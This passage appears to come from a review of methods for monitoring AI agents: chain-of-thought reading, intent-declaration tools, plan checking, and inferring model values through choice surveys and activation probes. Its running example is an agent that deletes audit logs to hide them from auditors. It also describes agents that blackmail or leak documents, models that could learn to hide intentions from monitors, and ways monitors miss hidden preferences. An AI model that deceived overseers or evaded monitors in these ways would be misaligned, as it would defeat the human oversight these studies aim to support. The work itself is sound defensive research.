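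Some of the harmless examples may contain hazards. AuraGen treats a plan as harmless if nobody has injected a risk into it, but a language model wrote that plan, and Lu and colleagues found latent failures in 29% to 56% of model-written kitchen plans. If an unedited plan contains a hidden hazard, training on it teaches the guard to approve that hazard. Office tasks may produce fewer such hazards than cooking, but the researchers would need to examine the unedited training plans to find out.

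*StepGuard* (2026) objects that AuraGen labels only whole plans. The training data does not mark which step is harmful or show what the agent would observe after each action. *PROTEA* (2026), which uses language models to judge robots' plans either whole or step by step, also creates its test cases by adding harmful behaviour to harmless household plans. A more convincing test for either system would use plans that agents wrote before real accidents, such as those in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

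### Reading the agent's reasoning for intent

Two agents can propose the same plan for different reasons. Suppose both want to archive the logs in a folder that empties itself every Sunday. One writes in its reasoning that this will keep the disk from filling up again. The other writes that the records will be gone before the auditors arrive on Monday. Both plans need to be blocked, but the second agent also needs to be investigated, and a monitor that read only the plans could not tell which agent that was.

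Many current language models produce this kind of step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the reasoning and flags signs of harmful behaviour. The operator can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. The reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave that does not appear in the plan. Training typically rewards a model for its final output and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, so a model may learn to keep such an intention out of its answers while still writing it in its reasoning.

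A monitor can also catch an honest mistake by reading the agent's reasoning. If the agent writes "the archive folder is permanent", the monitor can compare that belief with the folder's settings. But if the agent never considers the settings, it will write nothing about them, and neither its reasoning nor its plan will look wrong to the monitor.

A monitor can't assume that the text gives the real reasons for a plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that chains of thought are often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning but do not always reflect what it computes internally. According to Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, reading the reasoning is an effective way to detect misbehaviour in today's models, but changes in training, data or scale could make it less effective. (Training an agent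 on the monitor's verdicts, for example, may teach it to write more acceptable reasoning.)

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that successful monitoring depends on both the monitor and the agent. A smarter monitor can make better predictions from the same text, and some agents' thoughts may be harder to understand. A detection rate measured on one agent is therefore weak evidence about its successor, so developers need to repeat the measurement with each new model.

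Agents would be even harder to monitor if they could control what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats current models' difficulty in doing this as reassuring. The difficulty makes the method more useful now, but a more capable model might not have it.

### A tool for declaring intent

Reading a full chain of thought usually requires a second model, which takes time and often produces a result only after the reasoning is complete. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *INTENT-AS-A-TOOL*, get a signal from the agent's own model while it is still reasoning. For each harmful behaviour they want to detect, such as leaking confidential data, they give the agent a tool that does nothing and instruct the agent to call it once it has decided on that behaviour.

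The monitor doesn't wait for the agent to call the tool. After each sentence of reasoning, it calculates how likely the agent would be to call the tool next:

s = p(D | C)

Here D is the tool for declaring the intention, and C is the model's whole context, including its reasoning so far. If calling the tool becomes the most likely next action, the monitor inserts a sentence into the reasoning, such as one in which the agent reconsiders and decides not to threaten anyone. The agent then continues reasoning from that sentence.

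The researchers tested five models in scenarios involving blackmail, leaked documents and obstruction of an emergency response. To find out whether the score detected harmful intent, they compared it with the verdicts of GPT-4.1, which read the reasoning separately. They measured agreement by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC ranged from 0.745 for the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, to 0.976 for the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B. A high AUROC here means that the score matches another model's reading of the same text, which may not have been honest.

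On Qwen3-32B, interventions timed by the intent score succeeded in 98.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for sentences inserted at fixed intervals and 72.7% for sentences inserted at random points. Much of the benefit therefore came from prompting the agent to reconsider, and using the intent score to choose better moments added about 14 percentage points over fixed intervals. Timing probably matters because agents that formed a harmful intention in these tests almost always acted on it.

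Some agents often don't call the tool when instructed to. In the document-leaking scenario, Gemma-4-31B-IT called it in only 25.5% of the runs in which it pursued the harmful behaviour. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many companies using another firm's model don't have. And someone has to name the harmful behaviour in advance. An agent might not connect the office plan with a tool for declaring "I have decided to destroy audit records", because the plan uses the word "archive".

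A program can also compare an agent's declarations about ordinary actions with the results. In *EPISTEME* (2026), a coding agent must state the type of every command and its reason for running it. A program records how the command changed the files and notes any mismatch with the declaration. If the agent said a command only read files but the command deleted one, the program would note the mismatch regardless of the agent's intent. This check happens after the command runs, so it can prevent harm only if the agent works on a copy first.

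### When the agent changes its plan

A monitor's approval covers specific steps from a specific starting point. It no longer applies if the agent changes the steps or finds the server in a different condition than predicted. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off. Checking everything beforehand requires a complete plan, while checking during execution allows for changes but cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated.

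Replanning can introduce hazards that the original plan did not have. Lu and colleagues used a common method called ReAct to let GPT-5.4 see the result of each kitchen step and adjust. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback didn't reveal hidden hazards, and the extra actions created more opportunities for them.

Suppose the monitor approves a plan to set the archive folder to empty itself on Sundays, compress the logs into it, and report to the administrator. The plan is safe because it keeps the original logs. After the second step the disk is even fuller, since it now holds both versions, so the agent decides to delete the originals. If the monitor checks only this new step, it will allow the deletion because a compressed copy exists. The folder will then delete that copy on Sunday, and the logs will be lost. The monitor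 would have blocked the plan if it had included the deletion from the start. To prevent this, the monitor has to check new steps together with the lasting effects of the steps already taken.

*PlanGuard* (2026) looks for departures by comparing each action with a reference plan. A separate planner writes the reference using only the user's request and the list of tools, so malicious instructions in a web page or document can't influence it. An action that matches the reference exactly may go ahead. Otherwise, a language model decides whether the action is still consistent with what the user wanted. This is a sensible defence against attackers, but it could well let an agent delete the originals, because doing so is consistent with a request to free disk space.

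Operators can avoid some lapses by approving alternatives in advance. *Soteria*'s plans can branch according to what the agent finds, so the office agent's plan could include a branch where, if the disk is still full after compression, the agent asks the administrator. If something happens that the branches don't cover, the agent has to stop at a safe point and submit a new plan. The office agent can wait after the second step because the originals still exist, as long as someone reviews the new plan before the disk fills up completely. A kitchen robot would have to turn off the stove before stopping.

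## Finding out what values an agent assigns to outcomes

Monitors that read an agent's plans and reasoning can miss a preference that the agent never gets to act on, such as the office agent's preference for deleting the logs when it lacks permission to delete them. To find such a preference, a monitor has to read the agent's values. Some planners store these as numbers, which a program can copy. Language models rarely do, so researchers infer a model's values from its choices between outcomes or decode them from its internal activations.

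### Values stored in a search tree

Many game-playing programs and some robots plan by building a search tree. The root is the present state, and each branch is an action or event that leads to a node for the state that would follow. The planner assigns a value to each final outcome, then works backwards to calculate the value of each first action, which programmers call backing up the values.

Suppose the office agent plans two steps ahead. It can start by opening the log folder or by asking the administrator. If it opens the folder, it then chooses between deleting and archiving the logs. If it asks, there is a 50% chance that the administrator will reply the same day.

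| First action | What happens next | Agent's value | Value under the target standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the log folder | The agent deletes the logs | 10 | 0 |
| Open the log folder | The agent archives the logs | 8 | 9 |
| Ask the administrator | He replies that day | 6 | 6 |
| Ask the administrator | He does not reply | 0 | 6 |

Where the agent chooses, the planner passes back the highest value, so opening the folder is worth max(10, 8) = 10. Where chance decides, the planner passes back the average, so asking is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. The agent therefore opens the folder. A planner that also counts rewards along the way and discounts later ones uses the rule

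Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for action a and V(s′) is the backed-up value of the state s′ that it leads to.

The same arithmetic on the standard's column gives 9 for opening the folder and 6 for asking. A monitor that logged only the values of the two first actions would show the agent and the standard agreeing on what to do first. But the 9 applies only if the logs are then archived. This agent will delete them, which makes opening the folder worth 0 under the standard, so it should ask instead. The monitor has to follow the branches the agent would actually take and apply the standard to their outcomes.

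At each node, a monitor can log the predicted state, the available actions, their values, the probabilities of any chance events and the branch the planner prefers. This separates the agent's values from its beliefs, which a single Q-value combines. If the predicted state after deletion still contains the audit records, the world model is wrong. If the predicted state shows that the records are gone and the value is still 10, the agent places little value on keeping them. Planners that sample the tree, such as Monte Carlo tree search, also store how often they have visited each node. The monitor should log that count too, since an average over three visits can change a lot after a fourth.

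The tree contains no value for a branch that the planner never added. If the planner leaves out actions that the agent has no permission to take, deletion won't appear, and the log will look as harmless as Plan B. Engineers can find the missing value by adding the forbidden branch to a copy of the tree and having the planner evaluate it there. Outcomes beyond the tree's horizon are harder to check. Where the tree stops, many planners use a neural network to estimate the value of everything that comes later. If the auditors arrive in 200 steps and the tree covers 20, their visit can affect the values only through that estimate, and the monitor can't tell how much the visit contributed to it.

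### Forced choices between outcomes

A language model has no such tree to copy, but researchers can question it instead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers put most questions to a model ten times and presented the options in both orders, so each pair of outcomes yielded a probability instead of a single answer.

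With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and asking about each one ten times would take more than a million questions per model. The researchers therefore started with a random selection of pairs and then added the most informative ones, whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

To turn the answers into values, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which is a type of random-utility model. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and standard deviation σ(o). In each comparison, the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

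P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability.

For the office agent, let x be "the disk has free space and the audit records no longer exist", with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6. Let y be "the disk has free space and the records are in the archive", with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the agent chooses x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79%. In practice, the researchers know the percentages and search for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce them. The scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a monitor can't directly compare an agent's 1.0 with a 1.0 from the standard.

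Because the question is about outcomes, this method can also reveal that an agent prefers a forbidden action, such as deleting something, without anyone giving it permission to act.

### Testing whether the choices fit together

A computer can fit a utility function to any answers, even random ones, so the fit means little unless the answers are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples of outcomes. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The utilities fitted to larger models also predicted comparisons outside the fitting data more accurately.

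Another test measured how consistently models value uncertain outcomes. A consistent agent should value a coin flip between $100 and nothing at the average of its utilities for the two results. Larger models came closer to this, even when the question gave no probabilities and the model had to supply its own, as with an election.

The researchers also checked whether models value a state according to the outcomes it is likely to lead to, as a search tree does when it backs up values. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. If the final states are worth 1 and 0, and the starting states lead to the better one 70% and 20% of the time, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the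 chance of a promotion. This matters for a monitor because a model may value an intermediate state, such as having administrator rights, only for what it leads to.

Some of the values themselves were alarming. The researchers gave models choices between different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, by finding the numbers of lives in each country to which the model assigned equal utility. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

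In a further test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. The utilities therefore predict even a model's written answers imperfectly, and the test does not show how closely its actions follow them.

### A simulated citizens' assembly as the standard

To compare an agent's utilities with an ethical standard, a monitor needs the standard's answers to the same questions. Mazeika and colleagues obtained theirs from an imitation of a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot represent the wider public. They drew profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, with details such as age, occupation, income and state of residence, and assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then played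 the citizens. Six of them voted on each pair of outcomes, and the share who preferred the first became the target probability:

p(x ≻ y) = votes for x / 6

The questions covered 373 outcomes. On 2,550 test questions, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time. After the researchers trained it to match the target probabilities on 10,196 other questions, agreement rose to 90.6%. The model also named its own highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6% before training.

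In the office server example, the same measure would compare the three pairs among Plans A, B and C. The agent and the standard agree on only one pair, both ranking archiving above asking, so agreement is one in three. An average over thousands of questions can hide a disagreement like this. After training, the small model still disagreed with the majority on about 240 of the test questions, and an operator would want to know whether any involved destroying records.

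The assembly is also an unreliable standard. Six votes give only a rough measure of opinion. If 60% of the simulated population prefers x, a panel of six drawn at random has a majority for x only 54% of the time, splits evenly 28% of the time and has a majority for y 18% of the time. The simulated citizens vote without any discussion, although discussion is much of the reason for holding an assembly. One language model also plays all of them. Russo and colleagues found that models reproduce divided moral opinion badly, so an operator who wanted to know what the public thinks would do better to ask people.

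### When the form of the question changes the answer

The main objection to this method is that a model's answers depend on how researchers ask. Models often favour an option because of its position. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first option, Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias towards it, and GPT-4o had little or none. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives 50% for every pair, and the fitted utilities contain no information about its values.

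Mazeika and colleagues argue that in capable models, position bias expresses indifference. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. In doubtful cases, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Averaging the two orders turned these cases into ties and made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This is good evidence for models that switch when the stakes change, but it doesn't make the results reliable for a model like Llama 3.2 3B. Later researchers have adopted the practice of averaging. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.1 about each pair ten times, five in each order, and treating opposite answers as a weak preference.

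Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained strongly correlated across all these changes. This is reassuring, especially for the logs, which resemble what a working agent has in its context. But a correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes can be high even if many close comparisons flip, because almost any wording will leave outcomes like an asteroid impact near the bottom. A monitor has to get the close comparisons right, such as archiving versus deletion.

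In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the finding about lives by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. They used a four-point scale with no middle option and a five-point scale that included "no preference". On the four-point scale, the model ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that forced choices can make a model appear to have a bias it would not otherwise express.

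They also gave five models survey questions on other subjects and changed only the order of the answer scale, or whether the model had to reply with a number or words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. *Utility Engineering* appeared before this criticism, and its argument about indifference addresses only part of it, because averaging the two orders removes a preference for the letter "A" but not one that appears because the model has to pick something.

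Neutral answers are common. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also reply "equal preference" or "depends", and the share of such replies to questions about their stated preferences ranged from 48.2% to 100%. But developers train models to treat people equally, so a model may have learned to say it has "no preference" between two countries while still tending to favour one of them. Neither Khan and colleagues' experiment nor the original one can settle whether this happens.

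A monitor can ask with and without a neutral option, and treat a preference as firm only if it appears both times. For the office agent, the neutral option is realistic because the agent can usually ask someone. An agent that must choose at once, such as a self-driving car about to hit something, has no neutral option, so its forced choices are the relevant ones.

More varied questions may help too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines ten established tests from economics with five new ones, including tasks in which the model divides a budget between itself and others. It estimates preferences and decision errors together. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that one ranking underlies all of a model's choices. If a model switches between rankings depending on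 the role in its prompt, a single fitted utility would average them and might describe none of them well.

### Whether more of a good thing counts for more

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the earlier tests of coherence were demanding enough. An agent that prefers keeping a month of audit records to having a faster server should also prefer keeping a year of records to having the faster server. A monitor relies on this kind of inference whenever it applies an agent's measured values to an outcome the agent wasn't asked about.

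The researchers took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" for each, with three weaker and three stronger versions of whatever made the outcome good or bad. They kept 100 ladders on which another model, GPT-5.5, reliably recognised the intended order. Sixteen model configurations then compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If pₜ is the share of trials in which the model chose rung t over a given statement, a consistent model should satisfy

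p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

On average, only 59.5% of these sequences did, even though the models chose the better of two rungs from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. When the models compared rungs with other outcomes, their choices often did not match that ordering.

| Model | Consistent sequences, reasoning off | Consistent sequences, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
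| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent, as GPT-5.4 scored below its smaller version, Mini. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, helped Claude and Nemotron only a little, and made GLM worse.

The test is harsh in one respect, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. The choices were far from random. A simple statistical model that knew the rung and the comparison statement predicted unseen choices with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.66 when the researchers shuffled the rungs. In another respect the test is lenient, because a model that gives every rung the same score also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices barely changed from rung to rung, so some of its consistency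 may come from ignoring the differences. (That can be reasonable, if even the weakest version is clearly better than the alternative.)

Consistency also varied by subject. When the models answered without reasoning, it averaged 68% for statements about life and species, but 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. The values a monitor measures are therefore least dependable on questions where people disagree, and those may be the questions on which an operator most wants to know what the agent would do.

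### Reading an expected reward from activations

A question-based method needs the agent to answer, and a model could learn to answer well. An alternative is to train a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from another model's internal activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to read what they call "value". They use the word in the reinforcement-learning sense and apply it to tasks such as mathematics problems. The reward r is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will get it right:

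V(sₜ) = E[ r | sₜ ]

Here sₜ is the problem plus the text the model has written so far. At each step, the probe estimates V from the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next.

The researchers trained the probe by temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the one before it. The temporal-difference error is

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

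and at the end of the answer it is r − V, the difference between the actual reward and the last estimate. Suppose the probe's estimates are 0.60, then 0.65, then 0.30 after the model makes a mistake, and the final answer is wrong. With γ set almost exactly to 1, as in the paper, the errors are about 0.05, −0.35 and −0.30. Training adjusts the probe to make the squares of such errors small over many answers, so that each estimate anticipates the next and the last one anticipates the result.

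To find out where the information lay, Xu and colleagues removed parts of the probe's input. Each number in the hidden state counts as a "neuron" in their terminology. They added up the absolute weights that connected each neuron to the probe and discarded the neurons with the smallest totals. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. They call the survivors value neurons, by analogy with cells in the brain that respond to the worth of a reward. (A second probe, trained on changes in the estimated chance of success from one paragraph to the next, picked out "dopamine neurons" that rise with unexpected progress and fall with errors.)

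Before the model had written anything, the value neurons gave only modest predictions, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, even with the best level of pruning for each case. The length of the question alone gave 0.62. Once the model had finished its answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8. A monitor meant to give a warning before the agent acts would have an AUROC closer to 0.67.

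### Switching the value neurons off

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model uses the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in layers 2 to 5, one layer at a time, and had a version of Qwen 2.5 7B solve MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of neurons chosen in other ways.

| Neurons switched off | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst layer |
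|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | – |
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Neurons from a probe for the next word | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2% |

Switching off the value neurons in layer 2 damaged reasoning more than factual recall. Accuracy on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

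This shows that the model's reasoning depends on these neurons, but not that it depends on them because they represent value. Xu and colleagues call the results preliminary. They don't yet know whether probes trained on different sets of answers would select the same neurons, and some of the selected neurons may just have unusually large activations. Switching off neurons with very large activations in layer 2 left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

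They also did not test models above 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear reward, such as open-ended writing. Because the probe estimates the current model's chance of success, it may need retraining when the model changes substantially.

### Success is not moral worth

None of this measures whether the model considers an outcome good. In the full-server example, a probe might give a high value to the moment before the agent deletes the logs, because deletion reliably frees the disk and completes the task. A careful archiving plan that was equally certain to work would get an equally high value. An ethical monitor would be wrong to treat a high value as the model's approval, although a sudden drop could still be a useful sign that the agent expects to fail.

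Engineers could train the probe on runs that people had judged, so that it predicts whether the people affected would accept the result instead of whether the answer is correct. Its estimate of the chance of an acceptable result could help a monitor. But the probe would still read a prediction from the agent's activations, not a preference. An agent can predict that the auditors will object if it deletes the logs, and delete them anyway.

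The probes in *Utility Engineering* come closer to reading moral valuations. Mazeika and colleagues gave each model descriptions of outcomes, one at a time, and trained a linear probe to predict the mean and variance of the utilities they had inferred from the model's choices. In larger models, the probe predicted preferences almost as accurately as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. Many of the outcomes had obvious moral weight, such as falling poverty and mass destruction. A monitor could use such a probe to score a predicted outcome in one pass through the model, which is faster than comparing it with dozens of others.

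However, such a probe is trained on the model's forced choices, so it reproduces any distortion in them. If GPT-4o ranks countries only because it has to pick one, a probe trained on its answers will learn that ranking too. To detect a model that hides its preferences, researchers would need labels from another source, such as what the model does when it has a real opportunity to act.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

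| Source of the values | Access needed | What the number means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree | The planner's stored nodes | Expected return, given the planner's rewards and world model | Forbidden or unexplored actions, and events beyond the horizon |
| Choices between outcomes | Permission to ask the model many questions | Relative preference among the listed outcomes | Outcomes that nobody listed, and preferences the model doesn't report |
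| Value neurons (Xu and colleagues) | Internal activations and many runs with known rewards | Expected chance of a correct answer | Any harm that the reward leaves out |
| Utility probes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Internal activations and the model's answers to many questions | An estimate of the utility inferred from choices | The same things as the choices themselves |

The methods also differ in when they can supply a value. A planner updates its tree for every decision, and a probe can take a new reading after each word. A survey of choices is too slow to repeat that often. Ajayi and colleagues needed about 420,000 calls for each model configuration, so an operator would have to measure the values in advance and assume they still hold during a task.

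A company that rents a model from another firm usually sees only the model's text output, so it can't use probes. It can still ask the model about outcomes, but it has to think of the right ones to ask about. If its survey leaves out "the audit records no longer exist", the company won't learn how the agent values that outcome, and the monitor will have no value to look up when a plan leads to it.

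## Whether the values a monitor reads are the ones that drive action

A monitor can read an agent's values correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do. Suppose a probe finds that the office agent ranks archiving the logs far above deleting them, but the agent deletes them a moment later. A network represents a value if someone can decode it from the activations, but it uses that value only if changing it would change what the agent does.

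If the values a monitor reads are not the ones that drive an agent's action, the monitor can err in two ways. It can give false reassurance when good values are present in the agent but don't influence the action. It can also raise a false alarm when its probe responds to morally charged content, such as a log full of threats, that the agent only plans to archive.

### Better options that the agent doesn't choose

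*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared what three open-weight models represent with what they do. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The study used two environments. In the first, the agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid to reach a goal and sees only the four neighbouring cells at each step. The second, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits an instruction.

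For the grid, the researchers defined the value of a move a from state s as

V(s,a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the cell that the move leads to, g is the goal and d is the shortest distance between them on the map seen so far, with unseen cells counted as free. For WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product it might click on, and averaged the final rewards. Linear probes then learned to rank the actions from activations recorded before the model had written anything.

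| Model | Grid: probe and agent right | Grid: only probe right | WebShop: probe and agent right | WebShop: only probe right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 42.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 40.4% | 39.8% |

The opposite case, in which only the agent was right, made up at most 1.8% of decisions in the grid and between 8.3% and 12.7% in WebShop. A monitor that expected the agent to click on whichever product the probe ranked higher would have been right only about half the time, even counting the cases where the probe and the agent were both wrong.

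The probes were trained on correct answers, so they may have picked up the information needed to rank the actions rather than a ranking the model computes. This is possible in the grid, where the prompt contains everything needed to work out the best move. But the probe used more than the distance to the goal, because it also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour.

### Changing the value inside the network

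To test whether the models could be made to act on these values, Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations in the direction that the probe reads. An edit just large enough to change the reading as desired had little effect on the agent's choice at any layer. A larger edit worked at some layers, but the pattern differed between the two tasks.

They then developed Natural Value Transport, which starts from the way activations change when the values change. In the grid, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. Each pair provided a change in the values of the four moves, Δv, and a change in the activations, Δh. From many pairs they fitted a matrix B such that

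Δh ≈ BΔv

To make a move more attractive, they chose a change in value, δv, and added αBδv to the activations, where α sets the strength. For WebShop, they fitted B to differences between pairs of products.

These edits shifted the agents' preferences more consistently, mainly in the later layers. For tests on complete tasks, the researchers edited layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B in both environments, and layers 50 and 51 of Qwen2.5-32B. In GPT-OSS-20B, they edited layer 20 for the grid and layer 15 for WebShop. Random edits of the same size did not consistently have the same effect, so the effect depended on the edit's direction.

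When the probe picked the better action and the edit promoted it, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30 of 100 maps instead of 14. The other two models reached it on 6 and 9 more maps, gains that could partly be luck. Average rewards in WebShop rose by between 0.03 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The decoded information was evidently good enough to improve the agents' choices, and the agents had not been fully using it. However, all these values concern success at a task, and a model might connect moral values to its actions more or less closely.

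### The cost of ignoring one's own beliefs

An agent with accurate beliefs and good values can still choose badly if it fails to act on them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this failure separately from mistaken beliefs and bad values. They recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 by 9 grid, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. They used probes to read its beliefs about its position, the key and the door.

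To infer its values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's actions to values that would explain them. Their version gives every state s a value g(s) and assumes that the agent tends to move to whichever neighbouring state has the highest value:

P(a | s) = e^g(sₐ) / Σ e^g(s_b)

Here sₐ is the state that action a leads to, and the sum covers all four possible moves b.

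The researchers then used the agent's inferred values, not an outside standard, to calculate how much value each action gave up. Suppose the agent thinks a folder on the office server has a 60% chance of holding temporary files and a 40% chance of holding audit records. It values deleting the folder at 10 if the files are temporary and −10 if they are records, and archiving it at 6 either way.

| Choice | Expected value |
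|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Archive the folder | 6 |
| Find out what it holds, then choose | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 |

If the agent deletes the folder, it gives up 8.4 − 2 = 6.4. Of this, 2.4 comes from not knowing what the folder holds. The remaining 4 is the belief–action gap, because archiving is better by the agent's own beliefs and values.

In Okcu and colleagues' test, the average gap was 0.467 when the model answered without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to bring the model's actions closer to its values, though the gap may have narrowed partly because the inferred values fitted the actions taken after reasoning better. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of unseen actions without reasoning and 45.2% with it, and guessing among four moves would get 25%, so much of the first gap may be error in the inferred values.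 Inverse reinforcement learning also has trouble detecting actions that depart from an agent's values, because it treats a careless action as evidence that the agent wanted the result.

### When the agent makes up its mind

The evidence on timing is firmer. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and had it choose a move immediately. They defined commitment as the point after which this choice no longer changed. In the median decision, the model committed 49% of the way through its reasoning. Before committing, it changed its preferred move six times on average.

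A value reading at the start may thus record a preference the agent soon abandons. Waiting for the agent to write down its decision is also a poor plan, because where the reasoning contained an explicit decision, the model's choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

Corrected beliefs rarely explained the changes of mind. The researchers also asked the model about the grid, and at least one of its six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of 682 changes. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it anyway, so a monitor that checked only the model's beliefs would have found nothing wrong.

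When the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning in favour of its second choice, the model switched to that choice every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its first, and 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure. Pushing its activations towards a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. The researchers had picked the part of the network they pushed because it indicated how settled the model was, which may not make it a good place to change the move. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different kind of edit, so one failed edit is weak evidence that a network ignores a value.

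### Declared values and chosen actions

Values inferred from a model's answers have a similar problem. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people two tests of the same ten values, which include security, benevolence and power. One was a standard questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble short portraits. The other presented dilemmas from Reddit posts, each with four actions that expressed different values.

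The models made almost identical choices in the dilemmas, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference arises because each person answered only about 107 dilemmas, while most of the models answered 15,000. When Huang and colleagues averaged the people's choices, the average also correlated with the models' choices at 0.99.

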